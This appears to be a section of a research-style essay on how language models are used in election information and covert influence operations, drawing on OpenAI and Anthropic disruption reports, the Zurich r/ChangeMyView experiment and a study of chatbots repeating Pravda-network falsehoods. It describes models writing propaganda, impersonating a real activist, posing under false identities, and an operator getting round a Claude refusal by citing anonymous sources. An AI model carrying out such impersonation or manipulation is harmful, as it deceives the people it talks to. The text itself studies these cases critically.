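Campaigns don't have to pay for attention when voters go to a chatbot with their own questions. In polling around California's June primary, reported by Higher Ground Labs (2026), which invests in campaign technology for the American left, 15% of voters planned to use an AI chatbot to learn about candidates. Another 62% planned to use Google, which now places AI-written summaries above many of its search results.

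Such questions are still a tiny part of what people ask chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. These figures are consistent with the polling. If a typical user has 40 conversations in the month before an election, and 15% of users ask about it once, then only about 0.4% of all conversations will be about the election.

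A campaign can't write the instructions for these chatbots, but it can influence the sources they use. People who monitored chatbots' answers during the California primary told Higher Ground Labs that the models often cited local nonprofit newsrooms, public Facebook posts and the state's official page of candidate statements. When the models answered from their training data without searching the web, some described a prominent candidate's 2020 presidential campaign but didn't mention the current run for governor.

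Some of the people who presented these findings sell tools or advice to campaigns, and they had no evidence that better sources change votes. Still, supplying accurate material costs far less than buying conversations at $4 each, and many campaigns had not done it. Only one of the four candidates for governor whom the monitors tracked had submitted a statement to the official page that the chatbots kept citing.

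## What covert operations have achieved

Covert operators have as much trouble getting attention as open campaigns do, and most of those caught using language models never found an audience. OpenAI has reported on such operations since 2024 and Anthropic since 2025. Many produced hundreds or thousands of articles and posts that real people mostly ignored, but a few got false stories into the news. Neither company has measured whether an operation changed anyone's beliefs.

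### How investigators grade reach

Both companies use the six-category Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he became an investigator at OpenAI.

| Category | What puts an operation there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform | Kenyan political posts in batches of 50 |
| Two | It appears on several platforms or in several communities, but real people rarely pick it up | About 70 fake news sites run from France |
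| Three | It appears on several platforms and spreads to some real audiences | Russian accounts promoting the "International Burke Institute" |
| Four | Mainstream media carry it | Iranian articles by invented journalists |
| Five | Prominent people amplify it | The Russian operation "Dark Clark" |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None in these reports |

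The scale tracks where content spreads, so it doesn't measure how many people believed it or how much a language model helped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) places a Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic in Category Four because a radio station broadcast its content daily. But Russia's Wagner Group had created and funded that station in 2017, years before the operators used Claude.

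The grades also depend on judgement, so a difference of one category may mean little. Anthropic put about a thousand fake accounts aimed at Malaysia in Category Two, because they worked across several platforms without reaching real communities. It put a Bangladeshi fake-news operation in Category Three, although it had found no evidence of a wider audience for that operation either.

### What operators used the models for

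OpenAI's first report, in May 2024, covered five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. None got past Category Two, according to The Decoder. Some operators had the model write replies to their own posts, and some posted the model's system messages by mistake. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks, including ones run by scammers and hackers. In WPTV's *Evolution not revolution*, Nimmo describes AI as "new tools to do the same old job".

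Later operations automated more of the work. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake accounts and used Claude to decide how they should engage with other users' posts. Anthropic's 2026 report covers nine further operations, by governments, state media, private firms and political activists. Operators also used Claude for office work. In the Central African Republic, it wrote employment contracts that required loyalty to the president and to Russia, and scored staff articles to help decide whom to dismiss. Musser's cost formula does not include savings on such work.

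The models refused some requests, but a refusal can block the worst version of a message without stopping the campaign. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT would not help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. Claude refused to name real people as militants for the Central African operation, so the operator attributed the story to anonymous sources.

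Output has usually been far larger than the response:

| Operation | Output | Response that investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news sites run from France | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Little engagement with most articles |
| Bangladeshi fake news | At least 300 false stories and 1,500 headlines | No evidence of a wider audience |
| Russia's "Stop News" | 50 YouTube videos, among other content | About 5,100 views per video; its main X account had 172 followers |
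| Iran's invented journalists | Nearly 100 published articles | Few comments or reactions |

The "Stop News" figures come from OpenAI (2025), which found no sign that other people had shared the videos or that the media had cited them. High figures can also mislead, because operators can fake engagement. The software behind the Malaysian operation let users set how many artificial views a target should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for one million views on the prime minister's account.

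These cases match some of the forecasts that Goldstein and colleagues made in 2023. Firms now sell generated propaganda, as the French and Malaysian cases show. Generated text has disguised operations less well than Goldstein and colleagues expected, since the French network published almost identical articles on many sites within three minutes of one another. They also forecast chatbots that argue with people one to one, and there is at least one clear example. Anthropic linked an operation to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group. The operation had Claude study about 8,400 posts by a real activist, then hold live political conversations in his name with his contacts, who apparently did not know they weren't talking to him. Of the covert operations, this one most closely resembles the laboratory conversations, but nobody knows whether it persuaded anyone.

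### The operations that spread furthest

In October 2026 OpenAI put an operation in Category Five for the first time. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls it "Dark Clark", after Mia Clark, the invented head of a research group in Latin America. According to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026), the operation mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the operators released a fake recording in which a water company employee claimed that the government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz. The government denied the claim.

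ChatGPT had a limited part in this. The operators mostly used it to write internal reports for a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They also used it to write scripts for recordings and create fake leaked documents, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). Local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, produced much of the research group's published work.

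An official denial is good evidence that a claim spread, but it doesn't show that people believed it. Some Bolivians may have first heard the claim from the denial.

The operators of the Iranian campaign in the same report posed as seven invented journalists to pitch articles to small and medium-sized outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write to editors. They also used it to generate batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies. They therefore had much more success convincing a few editors than addressing the public directly, though even the published articles often drew little reaction.

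OpenAI concluded that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Anthropic likewise found that content reached the most real people when state radio and television carried it. In these cases the operators already had an audience or used someone else's, and the model made it cheaper to supply material.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a cheaper attempt to borrow credibility. Russian accounts used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, whose website listed famous academics as its experts. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked on the site were copies of work published elsewhere. Most of the promotional posts got few views, although related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The institute has disputed press coverage of the case, according to the Council on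 Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

### A propaganda site before and after it adopted a model

The best evidence of what a language model adds to an existing operation comes from *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), a study of DCWeekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. In December 2023, BBC journalists and Clemson University researchers exposed the site as part of a Russian-backed network. The site had started using a language model partway through its operation, so Wack and colleagues could compare its articles from before and after the change.

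Wack and colleagues examined nearly 23,000 articles from a Russian propaganda site and found that its output doubled after it began using AI (ScienceBlog, *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*). The site also covered a wider range of topics. In a survey experiment, people read articles from before or after the change, and the later articles were no less persuasive or credible (Dolan, 2025, *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*).

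This doesn't mean that the site persuaded twice as many people. Its total effect depends on three quantities:

total effect = number of articles × readers per article × effect on each reader

The study found that the number of articles doubled and their persuasiveness held steady, but it did not measure how many people read each article outside the survey. If the site had a fixed number of regular readers who each read one article a day, doubling the articles would halve the readers for each, and the total effect would stay the same. More articles on more topics might attract new readers through search engines, or make the site look more like a real newspaper. Either would increase its influence, but the study can't show whether that happened.

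The comparison of output has another weakness, because the operators were not randomly assigned a date to start using the model. They may have hired staff or received more money at about the same time. The model is still the most likely cause of much of the increase, since it rewrites articles cheaply.

Other research on Russian sites also focuses more on output than on readers. Casanova, Gadek and colleagues analysed 2,646 French propaganda articles from a campaign known as Storm-1516 or CopyCop. Journalists who have looked at readership have found little of it, as the title of CyberScoop's *Russian AI-generated propaganda struggles to find an audience* indicates.

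### The covert experiment on Reddit

For about four months, ending in early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested covert persuasion by posting AI-generated comments on r/ChangeMyView without telling its users or moderators. They measured success by the "deltas" that people who start a discussion there award to comments that change their view.

The Zurich researchers reported that their accounts did better than almost all human users. Linch (2026) puts them at the 98th percentile in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought. OpenAI's test had placed GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile, and Linch suggests that such tests may understate what models can do. But the two percentiles measure different things, because OpenAI paid contractors to rate the quality of arguments, while the Zurich researchers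 counted deltas, which users award to comments that change their view.

The accounts used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. More than two-thirds of the comments claimed an identity or appealed to the reader's identity. For some comments, a model had first used the reader's earlier posts to guess their age, sex and politics.

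When the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, users objected that nobody had consented and that the accounts had deceived people in discussions of painful subjects. The forum also bans undisclosed AI comments. The researchers replied that the question was important enough to justify breaking that rule, and that they had read every comment before posting it. After the backlash they decided not to publish their results.

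Their figures are weak evidence for several reasons:

- The researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or machine replies. The accounts may have answered easier posts or answered sooner, and most human users are not trying to win as many deltas as possible.
- People who post on r/ChangeMyView have invited others to change their minds. A delta may also be partly a courtesy, and nobody checked whether the new opinion lasted.
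- A high percentile can go with a low success rate. If 98% of users won a delta with fewer than one comment in ten, an account that won one with every eighth comment would rank above them while failing seven times out of eight.
- A false claim to be a rape victim or a counsellor can persuade because readers trust personal experience, so the results don't show how well the arguments would have done alone.

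Linch makes a good case that the deception also makes the experiment more realistic, since a real covert operator would lie too. The experiment is therefore some evidence that a dishonest operator can win arguments on a forum where people want to argue. People there have asked for a reply and will read it carefully. Few places online are like that, and most influence operations lack such an audience.

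### Fake accounts in the argument over chip exports

A 2026 investigation by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of sockpuppets (fake accounts posing as independent people) that opposed American export controls on chips and argued that the chipmaker Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. Tadepalli (2026) cites the case in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and doubts that a slogan from an unknown account has ever changed anyone's mind.

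That is probably right about most readers, but the number of accounts measures only how much someone posted. Anyone trying to influence export policy might care more about a few hundred legislators and their staff than about the public. They could succeed by making a position look popular, even if nobody found the posts convincing.

Paying people who already have followers is another way to create that impression. In January 2026, Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* raised the suspicion that a coordinated campaign was behind conservative influencers' attacks on a bill to review chip exports. If so, whoever ran it was buying attention that hundreds of unknown accounts could not attract.

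### What the lack of visible effects means

Tadepalli argues that persuasion in the laboratory does not carry over to the outside world, where people can scroll past. Tadepalli's main evidence is the 2026 midterm elections, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans. If the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

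Election results are too blunt a test to show whether campaign chatbots work as well as they do in experiments or not at all. Suppose chatbots had talked to 1% of all voters, and each conversation had the lasting 5-point effect that Chen and colleagues assumed. The vote would have moved by 0.05 points, which nobody could detect when the polls were wrong by four points.

The comparison with the polls has other problems. If an advertisement changed minds before the final polls, those polls would already reflect the change, so it would not show up as a polling error. Republicans might also have lost by more without the advertisements. Most of the experiments in which AI was more persuasive than people tested written conversations, which have little in common with a generated television advertisement.

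Tadepalli also relies on OpenAI's first report, from 2024, in which no operation got past Category Two. By the time the article appeared, OpenAI had reported one operation in Category Four and another in Category Five. These cases weaken the claim that covert operations using AI always fail, but they don't show that the persuasion found in laboratory studies also occurs in real operations, because most of their effect came from false recordings and planted articles.

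Linch is more cautious, placing current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion. Experiments suggest a higher rank, but Linch gives more weight to how little effect AI persuasion seems to have had in the world. Linch is moderately uncertain, partly because studies lag behind the newest models and may not bring out their full ability.

Linch and Tadepalli disagree less than their titles suggest, because Linch defines persuasion very broadly to include attracting attention, building relationships and spreading new ideologies. A model can beat champion debaters in a ten-minute text exchange and still be bad at getting strangers to start a conversation. The eight-week field experiment only partly supports this view, because the hidden arguments had little effect even on people who saw them. Simon expects the difficulty of getting attention to limit both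 helpful and harmful uses of AI persuasion.

Both writers also have to estimate how often covert operations succeed from the ones that investigators caught. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 of 100 operations reach a real audience. If investigators catch 60% of the failures but only 20% of the successes, they will find 54 failures and 2 successes. The success rate among known operations will be under 4%, although the true rate is 10%.

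There are reasons to suspect this kind of bias. Once an operation's content leaves Claude, Anthropic can track it only through public information. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) notes that China's strategy for covert operations emphasises locally run open-weight models, which neither company can monitor. Farooq's *Content Warfare* (2024) questions whether an AI company can be confident about an operation's reach across many social networks. Some operations may also have failed because the companies stopped them early.

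But the bias can also run the other way, because successful operations attract investigators. Fact-checkers had already noticed Dark Clark's claims, and Anthropic found the Central African operation after a tip from outside researchers. It is possible, but hard to imagine, that an operation changed many minds without any journalist, platform or rival noticing. Most likely, covert persuasion by language models has had small effects so far, though the evidence can't rule out moderate ones in places that few investigators watch.

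### Effects other than persuasion

Some covert operations can succeed without persuading anyone. MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026) describes a Chinese effort that used thousands of fake accounts, some of them to report dissidents' accounts to social networks. The operation succeeds if a network suspends a dissident or the dissident gives up posting, but the Breakout Scale doesn't count this kind of success.

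Another operation targeted a handful of officials. Anthropic linked it with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operator used Claude to write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council as if they were independent witnesses. Anthropic put the operation in Category Three and could not confirm whether the material reached its intended audience. Likes and views would be a poor measure of whether it influenced a UN body.

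False stories can also reach people through chatbots. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, asked ten leading chatbots about false claims from Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network of websites. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. The questions were about claims the network was known to have spread, so the rate for ordinary questions must be far lower. Still, a website that almost nobody visits can influence people if a chatbot uses it as a source.

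Fake accounts may also make people distrust real ones. A legislator's office may assume that a bot wrote a citizen's letter about chip exports. Neither company's reports measure this, or whether hundreds of matching posts make an opinion seem more common than it is. To find out, researchers would need a social network's records of who saw the posts, and would need to survey those people and similar people who did not see them.
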